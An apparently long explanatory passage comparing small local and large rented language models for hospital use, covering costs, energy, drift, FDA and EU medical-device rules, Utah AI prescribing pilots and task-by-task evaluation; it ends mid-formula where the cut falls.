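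Spread over three years, Lang1's $180,000 training cost comes to $60,000 a year. NYU Langone would pay for training only once, because one copy of the model can serve all five of its prediction tasks. If the hospital used it for all five on 88,000 patients a year, training would add about 14 cents to each of the 440,000 predictions, which is ten times the price of a Gemini diagnosis. Lang1 is therefore worth its cost only if its predictions are better.

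Most hospitals could spend far less by continuing to train an existing open-weight model than by training one from scratch, although Jiang and colleagues found that the gains from continued training levelled off earlier. Elvas and Carvalho's review describes two projects that each used a single graphics card. In one, developers trained MediAlbertina, an encoder for Portuguese clinical notes, on 2.6 million records in about 28 days. In the other, a team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 24 hours on a consumer card, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. A hospital that takes this route will probably spend more on labelling than on computing.

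### Why a small model can be expensive

Renting a small model is a third option, but it can be surprisingly expensive. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal put 3,076 exam questions to each model and recorded what they paid. The table gives the average price per token, with input and output combined.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per question | Price per million tokens | Price per 1,000 correct answers |
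|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1,700 | $0.03 | $0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 1,900 | $0.08 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 2,000 | $0.14 | $0.32 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 5,700 | $0.16 | $1.09 |
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 1,800 | $1.41 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Undisclosed | 1,600 | $1.79 | $3.29 |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 1,600 | $4.03 | $7.69 |

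MedGemma 4B is half the size of Llama 3.1 8B but cost about 45 times as much per token. The marketplace that supplied most of the models did not offer MedGemma, so the researchers rented it from a specialist company. When a model has few customers, its hardware sits idle for much of the day, and those customers have to pay for the idle time. This probably explains most of the difference, though the company's profit margin could also contribute.

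Qwen 3.5 9B was also expensive, despite its low price per token, because it wrote so much. A correct answer from it cost over three times as much as one from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the questions without answer choices, its replies were much shorter, and 1,000 correct answers cost only $0.14. A hospital that compares only prices per token can badly misjudge what it will pay. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model with a lower price per token can cost up to 28 times as much in total.

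DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheap for its size because it uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. All 284 billion must be held in memory, which makes the model expensive for a hospital to host. But the computing needed per token is closer to a small model's, and a provider with many customers can use the same memory to serve them all. V4 Flash's accuracy was within about a point of GPT-5.6 Luna's, at a tenth of the price.

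DeepLens's 7-billion-parameter model costs about $0.30 per million tokens to run on a fully used card. Providers charged a tenth of that for Llama 3.1 8B and half of it for the far larger V4 Flash. These ratios are rough because the mix of input and output tokens differs between the studies, but a hospital can pay more to run a small model than to rent a large one.

### Falling prices

Models of a given ability have become much cheaper. GPT-4 cost $30 to $60 per million tokens in 2023. (Elvas and Carvalho list this price for GPT-3.5 and a much lower one for GPT-4, but they almost certainly swapped the two.) Qwen 3.5 9B, which beats that version of GPT-4 on US licensing questions, cost $0.16, about 1/200 of GPT-4's lower price. Qwen writes long answers, so the price per question fell less, by about 20-fold if GPT-4 used a tenth as many tokens.

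When the price of a rented query falls tenfold, the break-even volume rises at least tenfold. In the earlier example, it would go from 4.7 million queries a year to 47 million. A hospital that buys a server to save on rental will therefore save money only if rental prices do not fall too far while it keeps the hardware. Local models improve too, so the same server can do more each year, but the engineer's salary does not fall with the price of tokens.

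### How to work out the energy

The energy for one query is the server's power multiplied by the time it runs, divided by the number of queries it serves in that time. Cooling and other overheads add to this. Suppose a server draws 10 kW and overheads add 20%, for a total of 12 kWh in an hour. Each query uses 0.3 watt-hours if the server answers 40,000 in that hour, but 30 watt-hours if it answers only 400. A lightly loaded server draws less power, so the real gap would be smaller, but still large.

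A processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token it generates. Sharing works because one fetch can produce the next token for many users at once, which is called batching. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, note that extra queries in a batch add only marginally to the cost. They also point out that the largest data centres usually have the lowest overheads, which also favours renting.

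Size still matters when the load is the same. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues derived a formula for the energy of a query and fitted it to measurements of 13 models on H100 processors, with an average error of 12%:

E = θ₁d²L·T_in + θ₂dLR(T_in·T_out + T_out²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃dL)T_out

T_in and T_out are the numbers of input and output tokens. L is the number of layers in the model, d is its width (how many numbers represent each token inside it), and R reflects how much data about earlier tokens it has to store. The θs are constants fitted to the measurements. The formula adds the energy used to process the prompt, to refer back to earlier text during generation, and to do the remaining work for each new token.

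Llama-3.1-70B is twice as wide as the 8B version and has 2.5 times as many layers. If the formula holds at that size, reading the same prompt takes 2² × 2.5 = 10 times the energy, while the last term grows at most fivefold. The larger model stores data about earlier tokens more compactly for its size, so looking back at them takes only 2.5 times as much energy. A small model therefore saves the most energy on jobs with a long input and a short output, such as finding one fact in a 27,000-token patient record.

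The way a hospital uses a model can matter as much as its size. The same study estimates that a typical request to an AI agent uses 13 times the energy of an ordinary one, mainly because the prompt is much longer. Reusing the computation for repeated parts of the prompt cuts this to 4.8 times. Longer reasoning raised accuracy, but beyond a moderate length, energy use grew faster than accuracy. The measurements come from older open models that use all their parameters for every token, so they may not apply to models like V4 Flash.

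### An encoder and four Llamas on a laptop

Elvas and Carvalho compared the accuracy and energy use of five models that searched 20 reports from a Lisbon hospital for eight kinds of information, such as diagnoses, drugs and doses. An oncology specialist had marked 149 items in the same reports. MediAlbertina had been fine-tuned for this kind of work, while the Llama models got instructions and two examples. All five ran on a laptop without a separate graphics card.

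| Model | F1 | Time for 20 reports | Estimated energy per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediAlbertina, 1.5 billion | 0.430 | 79 seconds | 0.03 Wh |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.096 | 30 minutes | 0.7 Wh |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.123 | 82 minutes | 2.0 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.097 | 103 minutes | 2.6 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.097 | 125 minutes | 3.1 Wh |

The Llama models took 23 to 95 times as long as the encoder and found fewer than one item in ten. They were slower partly because a generative model writes out its findings token by token, while an encoder labels a whole passage at once. The software also tried each report up to three times if the answer was unusable, which added to the delay.

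Elvas and Carvalho assumed that the laptop drew 30 W whatever it was running, rather than measuring its power, so the energy ratios are the same as the time ratios. Their results are evidence for encoders over prompted generative models, but all five models are small, so the study doesn't compare small models with frontier ones.

The encoder also wasn't good enough to use without human checking. About 205 of the 302 items it marked were wrong. Removing those by hand would cost far more than the electricity. The slowest model used 62 watt-hours for the whole job, which cost about a cent.

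### Do small models save 10 to 100 times the energy?

Garg and colleagues write in their survey that small models cut energy use by 10 to 100 times through optimisation and compression, but they report no measurements of their own. They cite a paper by Luccioni and colleagues, which discusses why efficiency may fail to reduce total energy use and does not test small language models. They may have meant the citation to support only the end of their sentence, which mentions that problem.

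The Llama example suggests that a tenfold energy saving is plausible for two models under the same load, but a hospital's small model may save much less over a provider's large one if its hardware is often idle. Suppose the DeepLens card draws 300 W when busy and 50 W when idle. Processing the 10,000 cases takes about 51 kWh, or 5 watt-hours each. If the card stays on all year, idling adds another 430 kWh, bringing the total to 48 watt-hours a case. This would cancel nearly all of a tenfold saving. The hospital could recover the saving by switching the card off between cases or giving it other work.

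Training adds to the total. If each of Lang1's 64 processors drew its rated maximum of 700 W for 30 days, training took about 32,000 kWh. Spread over three years at 440,000 predictions a year, that is about 24 watt-hours per prediction, many times what the laptop needed to read a report. Running a widely used model can account for up to 90% of its lifetime energy, according to Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, but a hospital's own model may never handle enough queries to reach that share.

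A hospital can measure the energy its own server uses but has to rely on estimates for a rented model. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) found that the time a rented model takes per token gives a rough idea of its hardware and energy use. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) stresses that results depend heavily on where and how a provider runs the model. Estimates also go out of date quickly. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that Google reported a 33-fold drop in the energy used for a typical Gemini text prompt within one year. A gain of that size could cancel much of a small model's energy advantage.

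### If queries get cheaper, will hospitals run more of them?

Total energy use is the energy per query multiplied by the number of queries, so a tenfold saving per query disappears if people make ten times as many queries. Economists call this a rebound effect. When total use rises, they call it Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires efficiency to improve and demand to grow when the price falls.

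AI as a whole seems to meet both. Luccioni and colleagues report that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even as each generation became more efficient. Google reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019. But AI also became much more useful over those years, so demand might have soared even without the efficiency gains. Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Expert Assessment* (2025) counts rebound among the best-supported environmental risks of AI, while *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) describes research on such wider effects as limited and mostly conceptual. Luccioni and colleagues also note that forecasts of soaring computer energy use during the dot-com boom proved wrong.

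In a hospital, the risk of rebound depends on the task. Cheaper readmission predictions do not increase the number of discharges, and a registry receives the same pathology reports however much it pays to process them. But if answers to doctors' questions are quick and nearly free, doctors will ask more questions, and the hospital may add agents that query the model all day. Rebound is a reason to monitor total use, but not a reason to prefer the less efficient model for a fixed amount of work.

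### Which volumes and tasks favour each option?

For predicting readmission, few options would cost less to run than a local encoder. Elvas and Carvalho mention a small Greek encoder that processes a news article in 14.7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a year's 88,000 discharge notes would take 22 minutes. Even a clinical encoder 100 times slower would process them in a day and a half, so the hospital could use a computer it already owns. The main expense would be the staff who train and maintain the model.

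Using a hosted model for tumour staging costs little. A registry with 100,000 reports a year, at 1,500 tokens each, would pay about $270 at GPT-5.6 Luna's average price and $21 at DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Saving that money would not justify labelling 10,000 reports to train a small model. Better accuracy could justify it, since each percentage point means 1,000 fewer reports to correct, and a registry that has already coded thousands of reports by hand may have its labels at no extra cost. The registry could also use a small model for the easy reports and send only the hard ones to a large model. Elvas and Carvalho cite savings of 80% to 90% from this arrangement.

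The case for renting is clearest for doctors' questions, because they come irregularly and a local server would sit idle at night. If 500 doctors each asked five questions a day, 250 days a year, the hospital would pay $8,000 a year at 1.28 cents a question, much less than an engineer's salary.

A local generative model starts to save money only when a hospital has an enormous amount of text to process. Ten million short notes a year would cost about $27,000 at Luna's average price, less than half the $60,000 in the break-even example. Two million patient records of 27,000 tokens each would cost about $97,000, enough to pay for a server if it could process that much text. A local model also costs less to add at a hospital that already has graphics cards and engineers for other work, such as research or medical imaging, because a new task adds little to its fixed costs.

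## Who keeps the model up to date and within the law?

A model on a hospital's own server stays the same until somebody changes it. With random sampling switched off and the software unchanged, it should give the same answer to the same note next year as it does today, so the hospital can repeat and audit its results. But the model becomes outdated as medicine changes. A rented general model improves as its provider releases new versions, but the provider chooses when, and may withdraw the version that the hospital tested.

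### How a fixed model goes out of date

A model that finished training in 2025 has no information about a drug approved in 2026. Retrieval can supply the missing guideline for the doctor's question about the patient with failing kidneys. Drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives, is harder to notice because the model goes on producing plausible answers. Gondara and colleagues, who have spent four years using language models at British Columbia's cancer registry, say that changes in clinical practice, reporting standards and patients cause drift. Simple text-matching rules also work less well when report formats change.

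A readmission model's risk estimates can become inaccurate without any loss of AUROC. Suppose 15% of patients used to return within 30 days, and a new follow-up clinic cuts that to 10%. The model may still rank patients just as well, but its predicted risks are now 50% too high on average. Retraining on recent records can introduce a different error. If nurses phone the patients the model flags, and the calls prevent some readmissions, the records will show high-risk patients who did not return. A new model trained on those records would underestimate the risk to such patients if nobody phones them.

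### When the provider changes the model

Providers often sell date-stamped versions of a model and keep each one fixed until they retire it, which may be soon. The New York researchers who compared frontier models with OpenEvidence began with GPT-5 in 2025 and had moved to GPT-5.2 by February 2026. The rival study was using GPT-5.5 by June.

A new version of a model can score higher on average but fail at a particular task, for instance by adding explanations that the registry's software rejects. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an outside company's model can affect what a medical product refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version it runs.

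A hospital that rents an open-weight model can move the same parameters to another host or to its own machines, whereas with a closed model it can only move to whatever the provider offers next.

### One new staging code

In January 2025, a new edition of the TNM system split the lung cancer code N2 in two. N2a means the cancer has reached one group of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, and N2b means it has reached several.

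A registry's encoder that learned only N0, N1, N2 and N3 cannot output a new code such as "N2a". It will keep returning one of its old labels, with no visible error. An engineer has to add the new labels and retrain the model on reports that contain them, which are scarce in the first months. With a general model, the engineer can add two options to the form and a line to the instructions on the day the codes change. Both systems need testing after the update.

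| Job | Local encoder | Rented general model |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the new code | Registry's coding lead | Registry's coding lead |
| Change the system | Engineer adds labels and retrains | Engineer edits the form and instructions |
| Label reports with the new codes | Registry staff, for training and testing | Registry staff, for testing only |
| Retest every N code | Engineer and registry staff | Engineer and registry staff |
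| Sign off | Head of the registry | Head of the registry |
| Do it again | When codes or reports change | When codes or reports change, or the provider replaces the model |

If doctors used the output to choose treatment, a senior clinician would have to sign off too, and the change might need a regulator's approval.

Gondara and colleagues recommend auditing a model in use about every six months, but an audit of random reports could easily miss this problem. Suppose the encoder is normally wrong on 3% of reports, and the new codes appear in another 2%, all of which it now gets wrong. In an audit of 300 reports, the expected number of errors rises from 9 to 15. If the registry investigated whenever an audit found 15 or more errors, it would catch the fault only about half the time, and it would also investigate a model without the fault in about one audit in 25. The registry would do better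 to check reports selected because they contain the new codes.

### Forty models or one

A hospital with forty task-specific models needs a named owner, a set of labelled test cases and a retraining procedure for each. Auditing 300 cases per model twice a year means checking 24,000 cases a year, which at a minute each takes one person 400 hours, or ten weeks. Tasks whose outcomes the hospital already records, such as predicting readmission, need less manual checking. The bigger danger is a single change that could disrupt many or even all of the models at once, such as a new records system that renames the headings in discharge notes.

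One general model for all forty jobs would remove most of the retraining, but the hospital would still need to test it on each job. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, reach this conclusion for drug safety monitoring, where staff sift reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. All four researchers work at the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

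The forty tests take less work to repeat when the model changes than when the patient population changes. After a provider replaces its model, software can rerun the old labelled cases overnight for every task with fixed answers. An audit for drift in the patient population needs new cases and people to label them. Tasks with prose answers, like the drug question, need people to review the answers each time.

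Training one model on several tasks is a compromise between maintaining forty models and maintaining one. Lang1 lost almost no accuracy when its developers trained one copy on five tasks, so a hospital could do one retraining run instead of five. But retraining for one task could change the model's performance on the others, so the hospital would have to retest all five. It could avoid this by keeping one base model and using LoRA to train a separate set of added parameters for each task. It could then replace one set without changing the others, and would have to redo them all only when it replaced the base model.

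### When does software count as a medical device in the US?

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whatever kind of model it uses. A program that extracts tumour stages for cancer statistics probably isn't a device, but the same program could become one if its maker sold it to help choose chemotherapy.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing by the agency's staff, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

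1. It does not analyse medical images, signals such as heart tracings, or patterns in repeated measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as discharge summaries, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without directing or replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

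The FDA normally expects a list of options under the third condition. In new guidance in January 2026, it said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, so its maker depends on the FDA keeping this policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the new guidance keeps much of the old policy, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation.

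The FDA's examples show how a small change in purpose or input can change the result.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of a future heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement | One appropriate answer, and time to review it |
| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Too little time to review it |
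| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | No enforcement | Works from the written findings |
| Does the same after analysing the image itself | Regulated device | Analyses a medical image |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Regulated device | Directs urgent action |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient | Regulated device | The user is not a health professional |

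A readmission model falls near the boundary. It produces one risk score from a discharge note, and doctors usually have time to consider the score. However, the FDA classes software as a device if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate. The fourth condition is also hard to meet for a model like Lang1, which outputs a probability without reasons. A small single-task model can therefore be harder to fit within the exclusion than a large one that shows its sources.

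When asked, the FDA said that large language models could meet the fourth condition if a professional can review the basis for the models' recommendations. For the patient with failing kidneys, an answer that lists the options beside the relevant guideline passages would be more likely to meet that condition than a bare instruction to stop the drug.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another submission. The maker can avoid this for foreseeable changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes and the tests that each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

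UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has such a plan. A clinician sets the patient's starting dose, maximum dose, target blood sugar and rules for adjustment. The patient reports blood sugar readings and symptoms by voice, text or manual entry, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may add newly approved insulins, update dose ranges to match clinical guidelines, add languages and accept data from new sources. Every change must pass all of its automated tests and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. The company must also tell users about each change.

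A new guideline on dose ranges could therefore reach patients without another FDA submission. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) says that a change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. Such plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, and the records for 12 of them mentioned a plan.

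UpDoc is also the clearest case of an authorised device that uses a large language model. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and six months later the company announced that the device used language models to talk to patients (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The FDA's documents mention only a voice and chat conversation service. The language model handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose, so the clearance is not a precedent for a chatbot that decides treatment on its own.

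The dose calculation is easy to test because it has fixed rules and a narrow purpose. If it depended on a blood sugar reading from 40 to 400, a current dose from 0 to 100 units and whether the patient had symptoms, there would be 361 × 101 × 2 = 72,922 combinations, and a computer could check every one after each update. The conversation service can't be tested this way because nobody can list everything a patient might say to it. The FDA's summary cites no clinical studies of UpDoc. It relies on software documents and on tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

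The FDA has not settled how to treat devices that rely more heavily on generative models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains the main proposals. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would evaluate the finished product for its intended use, first on standard tests and then, where needed, with real cases or clinicians. It might also accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, doubts this last idea because the agency has been reluctant to make that trade before.

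Under another proposal, the developer of a general model could give the FDA a file about it, and companies building devices on the model could refer to that file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it has no general exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

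The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that a notified body must assess. These makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. If the maker describes a planned change at the first assessment, making that change later does not trigger a new assessment under the Act.

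These high-risk duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review; White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| EU rules | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Makers of medical software | Already applies |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers such as OpenAI and Google | Since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
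| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, including emergency patient triage | Makers and users | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, medical devices that need a notified body | Makers and users | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) |

The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Meeting these requirements doesn't show that the model can stage a tumour, and a company that turns GPT or Claude into a diagnostic product still needs to meet the device rules for that product.

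### What falls on a hospital that fine-tunes a model

A hospital that fine-tunes a model for patient care takes on much of the work a device maker would normally do. It has to define the intended use, gather and check the data, test the result, record each version and investigate failures. If it buys a finished device instead, the maker does most of this work, and the hospital has to follow the instructions, train its staff and watch for problems.

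Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without involving a notified body. The device must still meet the regulation's safety and performance requirements. The hospital needs a quality management system and must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It also can't pass the device to another organisation, so a readmission model shared with a neighbouring hospital would lose the exemption. A model made under the exemption probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category for devices, because that category depends on a notified body's involvement.

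Fine-tuning is unlikely to make a hospital the legal provider of a general-purpose model. European Commission guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing used to train the original model, and a day's LoRA training on one graphics card uses far less. Changing a system's purpose is riskier. If a hospital used a general chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even without changing the model's parameters.

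US rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make or alter solely for use in their own practice. It is less clear how far this exemption covers a hospital group that runs its own model across many sites, so such a group should get legal advice before relying on it. In either region, privacy law applies to the patient records used in training.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

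A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 limits what an AI system can do, regardless of the size of the model. Adults who use an app from Nolla Health can get a first prescription for acne without seeing a doctor. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system offers only treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne.

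Physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Even if the first stage produces no harmful prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

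Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4% in the second stage, about 20 of the 500 patients would receive a prescription that the reviewing physician would not have chosen. Reviewing prescriptions the next day may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be reckless for insulin or chemotherapy.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and relaxes state rules only for the uses in Nolla's proposal. All parties must agree in writing to any change to the proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. The state does not endorse the product.

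Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the system in the pilot is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review. The system would probably not qualify as decision-support software excluded from the definition of a medical device, because it analyses images and, after the first stage, sends prescriptions to patients before any clinician has seen them.

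An earlier Utah pilot drew objections even though its task was narrower in one respect, since the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents this as routine work based on guidelines. The Utah Medical Board (2026) disagreed, arguing that each refill calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. A task that looks routine to the people automating it may therefore involve judgement that nobody wrote down. The board also complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. For the acne pilot, Nolla worked with the board before launch.

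### Does regulation favour narrow models or narrow uses?

Regulation arguably favours narrow models. The FDA has mostly authorised narrow devices, and a change control plan works best when the maker can predict every change. Wu and colleagues consider small models easier to document and validate, and think they fail in more stable ways. In their pilot study, a fine-tuned BioBERT found safety information in reports of drug side effects with an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for Llama-4 used zero-shot. Llama-4 also invented the positions of passages in the text, which is a serious fault because an inspector must be able to trace each finding to its source.

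The rules better fit the other reading, that regulation favours narrow uses of any model. The FDA's four conditions and the EU's device classes depend on what the software is for and what could go wrong, and neither limits the number of parameters. UpDoc's clearance shows that a language model can be part of an authorised device if fixed rules control the dangerous step. Utah kept the use narrow by limiting which treatments and patients were covered.

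The practical advantage of a small local model is that its owner controls the version. A company that builds a device on a rented model remains responsible for the device even when the provider changes the model. Running an open-weight model of any size on its own machines would solve that problem, if the company could afford the hardware.

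## How can a hospital match a model to a task?

Law, privacy and cost may rule out some models, but a hospital still has to find out which of the rest can do the task. Williams offers a procedure for this, FIT-SLM-HC, which compares a small local model with a larger reference model on one task at a time.

### Scoring the task, then the model

Staff start by scoring how much reasoning the task takes, how much outside knowledge it needs, and how much the form of its output can vary. Copying "N0" from a pathology report scores low on all three, while the question about the patient with failing kidneys scores high. A task with a low total is a promising candidate for a small model.

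Next, staff run the small model and the reference model on the task and calculate

accuracy ratio = small model's score / reference model's score

They also calculate latency efficiency, which compares the two models' speed, and check that the small model answers within a set time. The small model passes if it meets thresholds the hospital chose to suit the risk of the task.

In Williams's first example, a small model that extracted information from pathology reports had an accuracy ratio of 0.94 and passed. A second model, which summarised clinical notes, reached 0.73 on a measure of how much content it kept, and failed. A third, which predicted fatigue from wearable sensors, had a ratio of 1.53 against one reference model and 0.87 against another. If its own score was the same in both comparisons, the second reference scored 1.76 times as high as the first. A supplier could therefore make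 a mediocre model look excellent by choosing a weak reference. A hospital should use as its reference the best model it could lawfully and affordably deploy.

The ratio can also hide a large difference in errors. If the reference model is right 99% of the time, a ratio of 0.94 means the small model is right 93% of the time and makes seven times as many mistakes. If the reference model is right 60% of the time, the same ratio means only 9% more mistakes, but neither model is much use. For a dangerous task, the hospital needs to set a limit on the error rate itself.

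Williams collected published results for 22 healthcare tasks to see how the scales relate to performance. Of the 18 tasks with a total score of 5 or less, 16 had an accuracy ratio of at least 0.90, and in 13 the small model beat the reference. But in most of these comparisons, such as Lang1 against DeepSeek R1, the small model had been adapted to the task more than the large one. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of adapting a model to a simple task than about the effect of size.

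The average ratio fell steadily only on the reasoning scale, from 1.12 to 1.09 to 0.88 as tasks grew harder. Williams also expects small models to fall behind as tasks require more stored knowledge, but the collected results did not show a steady decline. The results could not be used to test the output scale. Nobody has checked whether different people would give a task the same scores, or whether hospitals that follow the procedure make better choices. The scores are a reasonable way to decide which tasks to test first, but they can't replace testing.

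### A local test in Lausanne

Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland ran such a test on its own French-language records. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports how six open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters performed on seven tasks. The team ran all six zero-shot on a server with three graphics cards.

| Task | Test material | Best result from a small model |
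|---|---|---|
| Find planted sentences | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 99.8% |
| Find names, dates and other identifiers | 3,687 records | F1 of 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Translate into English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarise for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | 0.17 out of 1 for word overlap, adjusted for length |
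| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | No model consistently satisfactory |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfactory on any criterion |

The near-perfect score came from an artificial exercise. The team hid two sentences in a letter, one naming a dinosaur Jackson and the other giving Jackson's colour, and asked what colour the dinosaur was. Success shows that a model can connect two facts in a long letter, but not that it understands the letter's medical content.

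A hospital has to remove identifiers before sharing records, but five of the six models scored zero for patients' names. One of the five, the medical model Meditron3-8B, answered "John Doe" every time. An encoder that the hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 labelled documents reached an F1 of 0.94. Those labels gave the encoder an advantage, but a hospital that already has them has little reason to use a prompted model for this job.

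Clinicians found invented information in 11 of 20 translations by another medical model, Meditron3-Phi4. Phi-4, the general model it was built from, had the same problem in only two. The team blames the fine-tuning, which had limited the medical version's output to about 1,000 tokens. Automatic scores of how closely each translation matched the original's meaning ranked Phi-4 first, but clinicians preferred three other models, so a hospital that relied on the scores would have picked the wrong model.

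A hospital can use small samples like these to rule out a model, but not to approve one. Ten neurology cases are enough to rule out a model that fails most of them. Mistral Small's 20 translations contained no invented content, but its true rate of translations with invented content could still be as high as 14%.

The team did not test a large model on the same letters, so the results do not show that the models failed because they were small. The paper also cites reports that even models like GPT-4 invented or left out important details in about 40% of discharge summaries. All six models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer small models are much better.

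Better prompts might also have helped. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* compared 23 models that judged how urgently patients needed an appointment. With a simple prompt, the more expensive models were more accurate. A more elaborate prompt helped the smaller and older models so much that price no longer predicted accuracy. A hospital should therefore try improving the prompt before it rejects a small model.

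Local models can do well on reports in languages other than English when the report states the answer. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* tested them on 300 German radiology reports. They were about as good as people at recording which organs had metastases, but worse at classifying how the cancer had responded to treatment, which takes more judgement.

The Lausanne team recommends that other hospitals define the task and the errors that matter, build a test set from their own records, measure safety as well as accuracy, and study the failures before trying again. A hospital can reuse its test set for each new model.

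### Letting a small model pass on hard cases

A hospital doesn't have to give every case to the same model. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and software passes the case to a larger model if the answer seems doubtful. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a human expert as the last stage. With two models, the expected cost per case is

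cost = c_S + c_V + p × c_L

where c_S is the cost of the small model's answer, c_V the cost of checking it, p the share of cases passed on and c_L the cost of the large model's answer. The hospital pays for the small model and the check in every case, including those it passes on.

The error rate depends on whether the software passes on the right cases. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give it as

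e = (1 − p)e_S + p × e_L + Cov(D, E_L) − Cov(D, E_S)

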